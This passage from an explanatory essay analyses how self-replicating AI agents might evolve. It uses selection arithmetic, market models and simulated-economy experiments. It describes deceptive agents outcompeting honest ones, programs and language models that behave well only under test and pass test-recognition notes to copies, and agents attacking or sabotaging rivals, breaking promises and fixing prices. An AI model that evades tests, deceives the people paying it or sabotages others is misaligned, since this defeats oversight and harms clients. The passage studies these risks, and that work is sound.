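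An agent needs about 2.2 attempts per working copy at a success rate of 45%, about 1.6 at 61%, and about 1.2 at 84%. For an agent on stolen hardware that spends most of its time on set-up, going from 45% to 84% would nearly double the number of copies it makes per day. Going from 84% to a perfect success rate would add only about another fifth.

The experiment is good evidence that an instance can pass on learned information that helps the next one, but it does not demonstrate natural selection, because the success rate can rise without any set of notes outcompeting another. A single agent that tried five times and remembered its mistakes might improve just as much. To test for selection, researchers would have to start several lines with different notes, let the more successful lines make more copies, and check which notes became common.

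*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) distinguishes a model that copies itself to new hardware from one that improves itself. An agent that passes notes to its copies falls between the two, because the model's weights stay the same but later copies do the job better than earlier ones could.

The improvement would also be slow on cheap hardware. According to volny.centrum.cz, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to set up inference, which means getting the model to run and answer. At that speed, five generations would take about six to eleven days, even if each copy found its next device immediately.

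### How quickly deception could spread

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the mix of types in a population. A type's share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by the average number of copies each agent of that type leaves and divided by the average for all agents. A type that leaves more copies than average therefore becomes more common.

Suppose that 10% of agents deceive their clients. Each deceiver leaves 1.5 agents in the next generation, and each honest agent leaves 1.1. The average across all agents is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.14, so the deceivers' share after one generation is 0.15/1.14, or about 13%. The ratio of deceivers to honest agents grows by the same factor, 1.5/1.1, every generation. Deceivers are the majority after eight generations and about 71% of agents after ten.

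Honest agents multiply 2.6-fold in ten generations during this time, while deceivers multiply 58-fold. Honest agents start to disappear only when the niche fills up and the average agent leaves a single successor. Until then, anyone who counted only the honest agents would see a healthy, growing population.

If defenders remove some of the deceivers before they can copy themselves, the result can reverse:

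| Deceivers that defenders remove | Successors per deceiver | Share after one generation | Share after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 13% | 71% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 11% | 21% |
| 40% | 0.9 | 8% | 1.5% |

The break-even point is a removal rate of about 27%, at which a deceiver leaves 1.1 successors, the same as an honest agent. If defenders also remove 10% of honest agents by mistake, the break-even rate rises to 34%. Selection can therefore work against deception even when deceiving isn't risky by human standards, but mistaken removals of honest agents weaken this effect.

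The same arithmetic applies if the model edits deception out of its own files. If more than about 27% of deceivers' copies became honest this way, deception would become rarer without any outside defence. Training a model to be honest may therefore bias its mutations towards honesty. The bias would disappear if somebody retrained an open-weight model to be willing to deceive.

Deception can become less successful as it spreads, as scrounging does among sparrows. Suppose each deceiver leaves 1.6 − s successors, where s is the deceivers' share of the population, and each honest agent leaves 1.1. Deceivers leave 1.5 successors each when they make up 10% of agents, but only 1.1 when they make up 50%, so their share settles at 50%.

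That assumes clients can tell the two types apart well enough to keep hiring honest agents. If they can't, they will trust all agents less. Suppose an honest agent now leaves 1.15 − 0.5s successors, which again is 1.1 at the start. Once deceivers pass 50%, the whole population starts to shrink, but their share keeps rising because they still leave more successors than honest agents do. Their share stops rising at 90%, where both types leave only 0.7 successors. Selection can ruin a niche in this way. alexwasburne gives a much larger example from biology: microbes that evolved photosynthesis released oxygen into the atmosphere and killed other microbes on a vast scale.

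### The argument that competition favours selfish agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Evolution has sometimes produced cooperation, as in ants, but Hendrycks thinks AI development lacks the conditions for it.

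"Selfish" here describes the effects of an agent's behaviour on people and on its own spread, so an agent can be selfish without selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. It counts this as selfish because it reduces human control, even though the people asked for the help.

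Hendrycks writes mostly about AIs that companies choose, copy and deploy. In his story, responsible companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The less constrained agents do better because they have the option of breaking the law when it helps them, even if they seldom use it. Companies with weaker designs then copy the stronger ones. A replicator shortens this process because it copies itself without a company having to choose it.

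Whether selection favours weak constraints depends heavily on what clients can observe. Suppose that the ability to steal from clients is worth $5 per job on average, after allowing for penalties. If clients can't see which agents are able to steal and pay every agent $40, an agent that can steal earns $5 more and leaves more copies. But if clients can check, they may pay $40 to agents that can't steal and $30 to the others. An agent that can't steal then earns $5 more per job than one that can, even counting the gains from theft. People pay for bonded couriers and audited accounts for the same reason.

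Hendrycks also expects evolution to be fast, because the number of generations matters more than the time they take. He imagines AIs changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour and passing through several generations in minutes. An agent can edit a text file that quickly, but selection can't favour a good edit over a bad one until the edit has had an effect. If the edit affects earnings, somebody has to hire the agent and pay it, and if it affects the risk of detection, defenders need time to look. The freelance agent needs five days to earn the price of one copy, so ten generations take seven weeks. That is still very fast compared with animals, but it leaves people some time to react.

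Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes countering it by designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He also warns that building altruistic agents isn't enough if other developers build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

### When a market can contain deviant machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a version of this problem in which the outcome depends on what buyers can see. In the model, firms use machines and electricity to produce goods. Each machine runs a program with a single setting, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to copy itself, program included, and only then makes goods for people. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets, so people can always unplug it.

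In the efficient outcome, h is 1, so each machine makes one replacement and uses the rest of its output for goods. Ely and Szentes then suppose that a copying error gives a few machines a slightly higher h. They call the market outcome stable if these machines can't multiply faster than the ordinary ones.

If buyers can read every program perfectly, the efficient outcome can be stable. Suppose the price of any machine with an h above 1 is zero. A firm that owns one would pay for electricity to make worthless copies, so it gives the machine too little power to make more than one copy. But transparency doesn't guarantee this result. If all machines happen to sell at the same price, firms give the machines with an h above 1 as much electricity as the others, and they spread even though everyone can identify them.

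If buyers can't observe the machines' programs at all, all machines must sell at the same price. The efficient outcome is then unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, leaving people with nothing to consume.

The case between these two is the most realistic. Buyers see how many copies a machine's parent made, plus or minus a random error of at most *a*. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* looks normal. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is no greater than x. Even if the market destroys every copy of a deviant machine that gives an abnormal reading, its growth factor per generation is at least

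h × G(1 + a − h)

At h = 1 the growth factor equals one. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of the error is continuous, so extreme errors are very rare. A slight increase in h then raises the number of copies in proportion but barely changes the chance of an abnormal reading, so the growth factor rises above one and the deviant machines spread. Ely and Szentes prove that this happens at any accuracy short of perfect, and that the only stable outcome is again the one without consumption.

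It can happen slowly. Suppose, for example, that the error is at most 0.1, and its probability falls in a straight line from the centre to zero at both ends. A machine that makes 5% too many copies gives an abnormal reading 12.5% of the time. If the market destroys the copies that give abnormal readings, the machine's growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many copies gives an abnormal reading only 0.5% of the time, and its growth factor is about 1.005. Such machines need about 470 generations to become ten times as common. With readings ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing deviants would need about 46,000 generations. The theorem predicts the direction of change, but better monitoring can greatly delay it.

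The result also depends on how buyers treat borderline readings. Almost every machine with a reading just inside the normal range is an ordinary one, so a buyer has no reason to reject it. A regulator could reject it anyway. In the example, a rule against readings above 1.08 would discard 2% of the copies made by ordinary machines and 4.5% of those made by deviant machines, which make 1% too many copies. The deviant machines would then multiply more slowly than the ordinary ones. Ordinary machines would have to make slightly more than one copy each to replace the discarded ones. This is a small sacrifice for stability, but no individual buyer would want to make it.

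A replicator that rents its own server is harder to contain than these machines, because it has no owner to ration its electricity. But a client who hires a replicator has a reason to complain if it neglects the work to copy itself, because the client is buying finished work and gets nothing from the copies. The owner of a deviant machine in the model loses no money, because the extra copies sell for as much as the goods they replace.

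### Whether useful agents lose to useless ones

Selection does not favour useless agents where agents earn the money for copies by being useful. A simple version of the evolutionary argument holds that useless agents should win because they can put all their effort into copying, but it leaves out this income. For example, a freelance agent that spends nothing on a client's web page saves $30 but loses the $40 fee, so it has $10 less for copies.

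The careful agent's main competitor is an agent that skimps. Suppose the skimping agent spends $10 on model calls for a $40 job and delivers a page that looks finished but doesn't work. If clients never check, it makes $30 a job while the careful agent makes $10, so it can pay for three times as many copies. If clients detect the bad work and refuse to pay with probability v, the skimping agent's average profit is 40(1 − v) − 10 dollars. The two agents make the same profit when v is 50%. Above that, careful agents leave more copies, and above 75% the skimping agent loses money. Reviews that warn the next client would lower the detection rate needed to favour careful agents.

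Clients judge only what they can see. Most people can tell whether a sign-up form works, but not whether it stores passwords safely. Selection would therefore favour agents that do the visible part well and save money on the rest. Human contractors have the same incentive, which is why cities employ building inspectors.

Selection also disfavours generosity more than usefulness. If two agents do equally good work, the one that gives its profit to charity leaves fewer copies than the one that spends it on copying. A population of replicators could keep serving paying customers well and still lose any unprofitable concern for people.

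### Programs that have evolved inside computers

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes the results. The first program was 80 instructions long. Random copying errors produced parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. As the parasites multiplied, they ran short of hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved to capture the parasites' processor time and use it to copy themselves.

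Nobody designed the parasites in Tierra, so it is good evidence that exploitation can arise wherever programs copy themselves with errors, and that exploited programs can evolve defences. It is poor evidence about how common exploitation would be among agents that sell their work, because Tierra had no customers and its programs could gain nothing by being useful.

Avida, a later system of the same type, did reward useful work. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In 23 of 50 populations, programs evolved to perform the most difficult operation. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it didn't evolve in any of 50 populations. Payment for work can therefore make usefulness evolve, even by random mutation, if customers also pay for the easier jobs that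 lead up to the hard ones. But Avida checked every answer automatically and without error, which is equivalent to having a client who can always judge quality.

Both systems relied on random mutation, whereas *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the changes. The programs competed in Core War, a 1980s game in which short programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. In each round, the language model wrote and revised programs until one did well against all the previous winners. Over many rounds, the winners became better at beating human-written programs that they had not played against before. The programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar.

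This is the closest of the three to an agent that edits its own files, because a model made purposeful changes. It suggests that directed changes and selection work well together, and that unrelated lines of agents might converge on similar behaviour. It can't show whether selection favours exploitation over trade, because Core War has no trade and a program wins only by outlasting its opponents. The researchers also ran the contests and kept the winners, whereas replicators would have to find their own resources.

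### Selection for appearing harmless

Any test that removes harmful agents also selects for agents that pass it. Some of these are harmless, and others behave well only while they are being watched. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) recounts an example from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

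Reproduction speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing, so they looked dead in the test but reproduced quickly outside it. The programs did this without understanding tests or Ofria, because deletion had left behind the mutants that happened to react this way.

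The deceivers in the table could follow the same path. Suppose defenders remove 40% of ordinary deceivers in each generation, but only 5% of a variant that behaves well under test. At the start, 10% of agents are ordinary deceivers and 0.1% are the variant. After ten generations, each type makes up between 1% and 2% of the population. Deception has fallen from about 10% to about 3%, so the tests seem to be working. But each variant agent leaves about 1.43 successors, compared with 1.1 for an honest agent, and after 27 generations the variant makes up the majority of the population.

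A language model wouldn't need a lucky mutation if it could tell from a task's wording that it was being tested. It could also leave its copies a note on how to recognise the test. Defenders can respond by changing their tests, which would make the inherited notes wrong, and by checking what agents have done to real clients.

Ofria also tried giving his test the same random inputs that the programs met outside it. Certain tasks sped up the programs' reproduction, and the programs then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. Some programs therefore passed each test and reproduced faster afterwards. An agent that defrauds one client in twenty could benefit in the same way. A test with a single job would miss the fraud 95% of the time, and testers would need 59 independent jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

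## Experiments with simulated economies of AI agents

The examples of freelance agents, scammers and deceivers all use invented rates of earning, copying and loss. Researchers can instead run agents in a small artificial world and count how often they work, share, steal and reproduce. Many such worlds use agent-based modelling, a method much older than language models.

### How an agent-based model works

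An agent-based model is a program that simulates many individuals, each with its own resources and its own rule for choosing what to do next. The classic example is Sugarscape, which the social scientists Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Building a world of this kind takes five steps:

1. Resources: sugar grows on a grid, more thickly in some places than in others, and grows back after an agent has eaten it.
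2. Agents: each agent has a store of sugar, a rate at which it burns sugar and a distance it can see. Its rule is to move to the free cell in view with the most sugar and collect it.
3. Interaction: two agents can't occupy the same cell, so they compete for the good ones. Some versions add trade or fighting.
4. Death and reproduction: an agent dies when its store runs out, and in some versions a well-fed agent can have offspring.
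5. Measurement: the modeller runs the program many times with different random numbers, records the results, then changes one rule and repeats the runs.

In Epstein and Axtell's simulation, agents collect sugar from the cells they move to and burn some at each step. An agent that holds 5 units, burns 2 and moves to a cell with 3 ends the step with 6. A few agents usually ended up with much of the sugar, although inequality was not written into this rule.

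In an agent-based model, the birth and death rates result from what the agents do, whereas in the growth equations the modeller chooses them. Modellers need to repeat each run, because a line with a single founder often dies out by chance, and someone who saw only that run could wrongly conclude that a viable kind of agent can't survive.

### Predators that learn to hunt

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) let agents learn how to act instead of writing a rule for them, as Epstein and Axtell did. They scattered 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey over a grid of a million cells. Predators lost health at every step and starved unless they caught prey, which they had to hunt in groups. A small neural network chose their moves, and training reinforced the moves that led to food.

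The two populations rose and fell in cycles. Predators multiplied until prey became scarce, then starved until the prey recovered. Ecologists describe such cycles with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which p is the number of prey and q the number of predators:

dp/dt = p(α − βq)

dq/dt = q(δp − γ)

Here α is the birth rate of the prey, β measures how quickly each predator catches them, δ measures how much each prey animal adds to the predators' growth, and γ is the predators' death rate. The populations balance when q = α/β and p = γ/δ. With the constants that Yang and colleagues fitted to their runs, they balance at about 17,900 predators and 1,640 prey when prey breed slowly, and about 24,100 predators and 1,270 prey when they breed faster. The extra births fed more predators instead of increasing the number of prey. Similarly, if honest agents became more productive, the gain could go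 to supporting more fraudulent agents, although most victims of fraud survive it and can become more careful.

When the researchers moved trained predators from the slow-breeding world to the fast-breeding one and switched off their learning, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. When the researchers left learning on, the predators adapted. This shows that a strategy learned in one environment can fail in another, but not that the cycles need intelligence, since the equations produce them without it. The study's largest run had two million predators, but it kept their number fixed and tested only whether they hunted in groups. In every run, the researchers decided which agents were predators, and predators could get food only by hunting.

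### Language models facing starvation

A language model can act in a new world without further training because it can read a description of the rules. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used this ability to build a version of Sugarscape on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when it stayed put, 2 when it moved and 150 when it produced an offspring. Each piece of food supplied 50 units. The prompt listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but set no goal.

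In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami where food was plentiful and agents could not share or attack, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their number grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had the resources to do so, while a minority saved up first. The researchers tested only this model because the cost of calls to the model grew with the population.

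This is some evidence against the view that agents with money will copy themselves only when told to. But the prompt listed reproduction as one of very few possible actions, and an agent with plenty of energy had little else to spend it on. An agent with a bank balance and a client's website to finish has many more ways to use its resources.

Masumori and Ikegami tested behaviour under scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a second version, they added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

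| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" | Shared in the "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

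Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Six trials without an attack also don't show that a model is peaceful, since they are compatible with a true attack rate of up to 39%.

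Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, partly because GPT-4o attacked less when told the situation was a game. A simpler explanation also fits this result, namely that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin. The choice to attack also had almost no consequences, because no food ever appeared. An agent that killed another gained at most its victim's 20 units, enough for 20 more steps, and then starved too.

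In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini reproduced often, shared little and did not attack. Attacking would often have benefited the attacker. One agent held 343 units of energy, as much as seven pieces of food and enough for two offspring, and the rules set no punishment for killing it. The agents' restraint probably came from their training, since the simulation gave them little reason to hold back.

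If offspring had inherited different degrees of restraint, selection might have gradually removed it. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world with this kind of inheritance, in which a language-model agent can spend a fixed amount of energy on an offspring that inherits its personality traits with mutations. Agents die when their energy or lifespan runs out. In one recorded episode, an agent took energy from a neighbour, the neighbour took some back and called it self-defence, and the first agent logged the thefts before withdrawing. Theft and retaliation can therefore occur in such a world, but one episode isn't enough to tell whether thieves leave more offspring.

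### Work, gifts and elections

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let agents earn energy by working. Without work, starving agents can only share or steal what they already have. Each of the main simulated worlds had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 per model call, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to the agents assigned to them if an automatic checker accepted the answer. Agents could also send messages, vote and give energy away, but the prompt did not suggest any economic strategy.

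In twelve of these worlds, running on GPT and DeepSeek models, the agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents were still running after the charge was due. Some transfers were loans, which the borrowers repaid within a day. Two of the worlds had no transfers.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without work. The agents there talked and held elections but never gave one another energy, which Zhang and Shang take as a sign that exchange needs production. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all six agents in that world stopped when they ran out of permitted model calls. They still had energy left, so a gift of energy would not have kept any of them going.

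A better-controlled comparison tested the effect of giving leaders power over work. Agents in all twelve worlds elected a leader, but in only six did the leader decide which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other six, the system assigned them at random. Giving leaders this power raised an index of inequality in work and energy by 0.085, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. It also reduced the number of days on which work went unassigned and shortened agents' longest periods without work.

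Leaders could exploit this position by promising work in return for votes. One agent promised another a puzzle, won the election and gave the work to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Across all 24 worlds with work, Zhang and Shang found 54 specific promises of this kind. The agents kept 15. Only two counted as breaches under a strict definition, in which the candidate won, controlled the work and withheld it even though every condition was met. A search of the messages alone produced 169 apparent promises, but many were requests or hypothetical remarks. Studies that judge agents' honesty only by what they write could therefore be badly wrong.

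In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they still competed for office and work. Removing a sentence that told agents to survive made little difference to how often they supported one another. The transfers seem to have depended more on a real threat of being shut down than on the instruction to survive.

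The twelve worlds produced 944 units of energy from 62 solved puzzles, but daily charges and model calls used nearly four times as much, so the economies were not self-supporting. Agents lived mainly on their starting balance. They lasted about 11 days on average, compared with about 8 if they had earned nothing. The experiment provides much better evidence about how agents treat one another as their money runs out than about how a growing population would behave.

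### When wealth decides which agents multiply

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), successful agents multiply. Each agent has a fixed bid, a balance of money and two prompts, one that determines when it should act and one that determines what it does. All agents run on the same model. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward from the task.

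Suppose a planner bids 2 and writes a plan, and an executor then bids 5, follows the plan and earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, for a profit of 5. The planner profits without receiving the final reward because its plan made the next step worth buying.

Each agent also pays rent between tasks. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt, and the system replaces it, typically with a corrected version. The system also creates new agents by slightly altering the prompts of rich ones. Each new agent automatically outbids its rivals the first time it could act, so it gets at least one trial.

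On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on a small Llama model improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run, but its average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent using the same model, with full access to the task, scored 51.9%. On a test of financial research, the population averaged 52.5%. Without new agents based on failed ones, the average dropped to 26.0%, and without copies of rich agents it dropped to 33.5%. Selection by wealth can therefore improve a population's work considerably, although the population did not reliably beat the single agent.

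Qi and colleagues also added a generalist that could use every tool to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. This fits the ecological idea that different kinds of agent can share a market by occupying different niches.

The payment rule leaves little room for exploitation. An agent that does nothing can get between the planner and the executor only by bidding more than the executor's 5. If it bids 6, it receives 5 when the executor acts and loses 1. The task checks the final result, so agents can't earn a reward for bad work that looks good. The experiment supports the argument that competition can favour useful agents when payment depends on real results, but it can't show what happens when an agent can profit by deceiving whoever pays.

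### Deceptive sellers and hasty buyers

Deceiving the buyer is possible in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had one group of agents shop for customers and another sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

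where V is the value of getting what the customer wanted, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the order. For an order that costs $20 on average, a suitable purchase at $18 gives a gain of $22, and an unsuitable one at the same price gives a loss of $18.

The researchers put false credentials, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions into some sellers' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller. How much a seller can earn from this kind of fraud therefore depends heavily on which models the buyers use.

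Honest sellers could also lose business just because they replied more slowly. Buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Selection in such a market would favour agents that answer quickly, even if a slower rival offered a better price. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

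Bansal and colleagues point out that their markets were static. A cheated buyer could not learn from the experience, warn others or leave a bad review, and a dishonest seller could not use its profits to copy itself. The models also date from 2025, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect newer models to be better buyers. In one test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy while older Sonnet models fell to 62%.

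Sellers can also exploit buyers without lying to them. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete on price, each with the same costs and with instructions to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. A market of honest replicators could still be bad for customers if the agents all used the same way to avoid competing.

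### Agents with conflicting orders

Agents can also harm one another even when none of them is short of money. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Over four hours, they overwrote one another's work. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that shut down rival programs and disguised their own code as a rival's, and some of the sabotage software copied itself.

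Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up their original orders.

These agents had a task, and another agent was in the way. They earned nothing from sabotage and were not fighting to survive. Two lines of replicators that end up on the same server could get into a similar conflict, even if both do honest work. The improvement with Mythos 5 is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that greater capability also lets an agent use force faster.

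Agents can damage a shared resource even when their orders don't conflict. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Copies of one model tend to choose the same tactic at the same time, so a tactic that would help one agent can leave all of them worse off.

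### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Could agents reproduce? | Could they exploit others? | What they did | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Predators could only hunt | Populations rose and fell in cycles | Without learning, predators died out in a new environment |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Yes, but not in the starvation test | Yes, by killing | Some models attacked, others shared | Calling the situation a game |
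| Zhang and Shang | No | Only through broken promises and unpaid loans | Gave, lent and traded votes for work | Making energy shortages harmless nearly ended gifts |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes, the rich ones | Hardly | Specialised and improved | Removing selection lowered scores |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Yes, sellers could mislead buyers | Took early offers, and some paid dishonest sellers | The buyer's model and the number of search results |
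| Anthropic's conflicting orders | No | Yes, by sabotage | Sabotaged rivals, then often made peace | Newer models reached a truce more often |

None of these experiments let agents choose between trade and exploitation while also charging them their real running costs and letting the profitable ones replicate. The experiments can show that particular behaviours are possible, and sometimes what makes them more common, but not whether trade or exploitation would support more replicators.

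The prompts are one reason to be cautious about applying these results to real agents. Masumori and Ikegami told their agents that they could kill for energy by including it in a short list of actions. Milder words than "kill" produced similar results, but every version of the prompt still listed attacking as an option. Many real agents have an email account and a wallet instead of a list of actions, and would have to think of fraud themselves.

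Language models are also trained on many stories about starving castaways, corrupt politicians and rival merchants. When a model attacks a neighbour or apologises for a broken promise, it may be repeating a familiar scene. The behaviour can still do harm, since a scam copied from a novel takes real money. But it is hard to predict what a model will do in situations that people haven't written about, such as deciding whether to fund a hundred copies of itself.

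Small samples further limit the conclusions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which 20 agents share a limited environment and the researchers can switch deception and reputation on or off. Because the model calls were expensive, they ran each combination of settings only once, as a preliminary exploration, so differences between combinations may be due to chance. Zhang and Shang handled this problem better by treating each world, rather than each message or transfer, as one observation.

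The designers also invented the payoffs. If an agent loses nothing by killing a neighbour, the number of attacks partly reflects that choice. The same is true of the loss from a bad purchase if a customer is set to value dinner at exactly twice its average price. Changing one number could make peaceful agents violent. An experiment with a single set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence about real markets, though varying the payoffs can at least show where behaviour changes.

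### A more informative experiment

Experiments on self-replicating agents should be based on real costs. *The Energy Society* (2026) partly does this by giving its agents a limited budget that shrinks with every token they generate and stopping them when it is gone. In its competitive version, agents sometimes gave one another self-serving advice. A fuller test would charge each agent a provider's actual prices for model calls, plus server rent and the cost of setting up a copy.

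Agents would also need to be able to earn money through both legitimate work and crime. Simulated clients could pay for work that a program or a person checks, while simulated victims with limited savings could fall for scams. The agents should use the same mailbox and wallet for both, with no list of crimes to choose from. All money and victims would have to stay inside a sealed simulation.

Copies would inherit their parent's files, including any edits. Two control groups would help separate the effects of inheritance from those of selection by wealth. In one, every copy would start with the founder's original files, so no edits would be inherited. In the other, copies would still inherit edits, but a lottery would choose which agents reproduce. If fraud spread only when wealth determined which agents reproduced, selection would be the likely cause.

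Experiments should vary enforcement and access to honest work between worlds. This would test the two-niche model's prediction that more honest work doesn't reduce the number of fraudulent agents. The prediction would fail if, for example, agents with regular customers stopped running scams and their copies did the same.

Nobody has done this at scale because of the cost. Suppose an experiment tests three levels of enforcement and two levels of access to work, for six combinations. If the final share of fraudulent agents typically varies by 15 percentage points between identical worlds, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 36 worlds per combination, or 216 in all. Zhang and Shang's agents each made about 23 model calls a day. At that rate, running 216 worlds of 100 agents for 25 days would take about 12.5 million calls and cost $125,000 at one cent per call.

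Even then, the simulated victims would be a weak point, because how easily they fall for scams would determine how profitable fraud is. Researchers could set their gullibility using records of how often people respond to real scams, and repeat the experiment with more and less careful victims.

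## Effects on markets, payments and wages

The amount of fraud in a market depends on how gullible customers are and on what deters sellers from cheating. Few buyers can judge a seller's honesty directly. They trust sellers because most sellers want repeat business, other customers would hear about a fraud, and a court could make the seller pay. Agents that can easily copy themselves weaken all three safeguards.

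### Why cheap copies weaken trust

Suppose a seller can make $10 a period by dealing honestly, or $100 once by cheating, after which nobody will deal with it again. If it can't change its name, it should stay honest as long as it expects to trade for more than ten periods. An agent with a loss rate of 5% per period lasts 20 periods on average, so honesty is worth about $200 to it. With a loss rate of 20%, honesty is worth only $50, and the agent makes more by cheating at once.

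If the seller can buy a new name for F dollars and start again with customers who trust newcomers, it can cheat in every period and make 100 − F dollars each time. That is more than the $10 it makes from honest trade if F is below $90. At $1 a name, cheating makes $99 a period, almost ten times as much as honest trade, but at $95 a name it makes only $5, so the seller does better to be honest.

Each copy of an agent can trade under a new name while keeping all of its parent's knowledge of the business. Bad reviews stay with the old name, so a customer who has decided never to use the parent again may hire the copy without realizing it. A court can't imprison an agent, and the agent can transfer its savings to a copy before anyone sues.

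*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) showed that free name changes also hurt honest traders. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. After each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

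If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, and almost all trade is honest. This rule fails if players can freely take new names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single fraud, but then one malicious player or one accidental keypress would end all trade.

A more robust convention makes newcomers pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. With an α of 10%, cheating newcomers about 58% of the time is just enough to stop established players from misbehaving and changing their names. The average payoff is then about

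1 − α/(2 − α)

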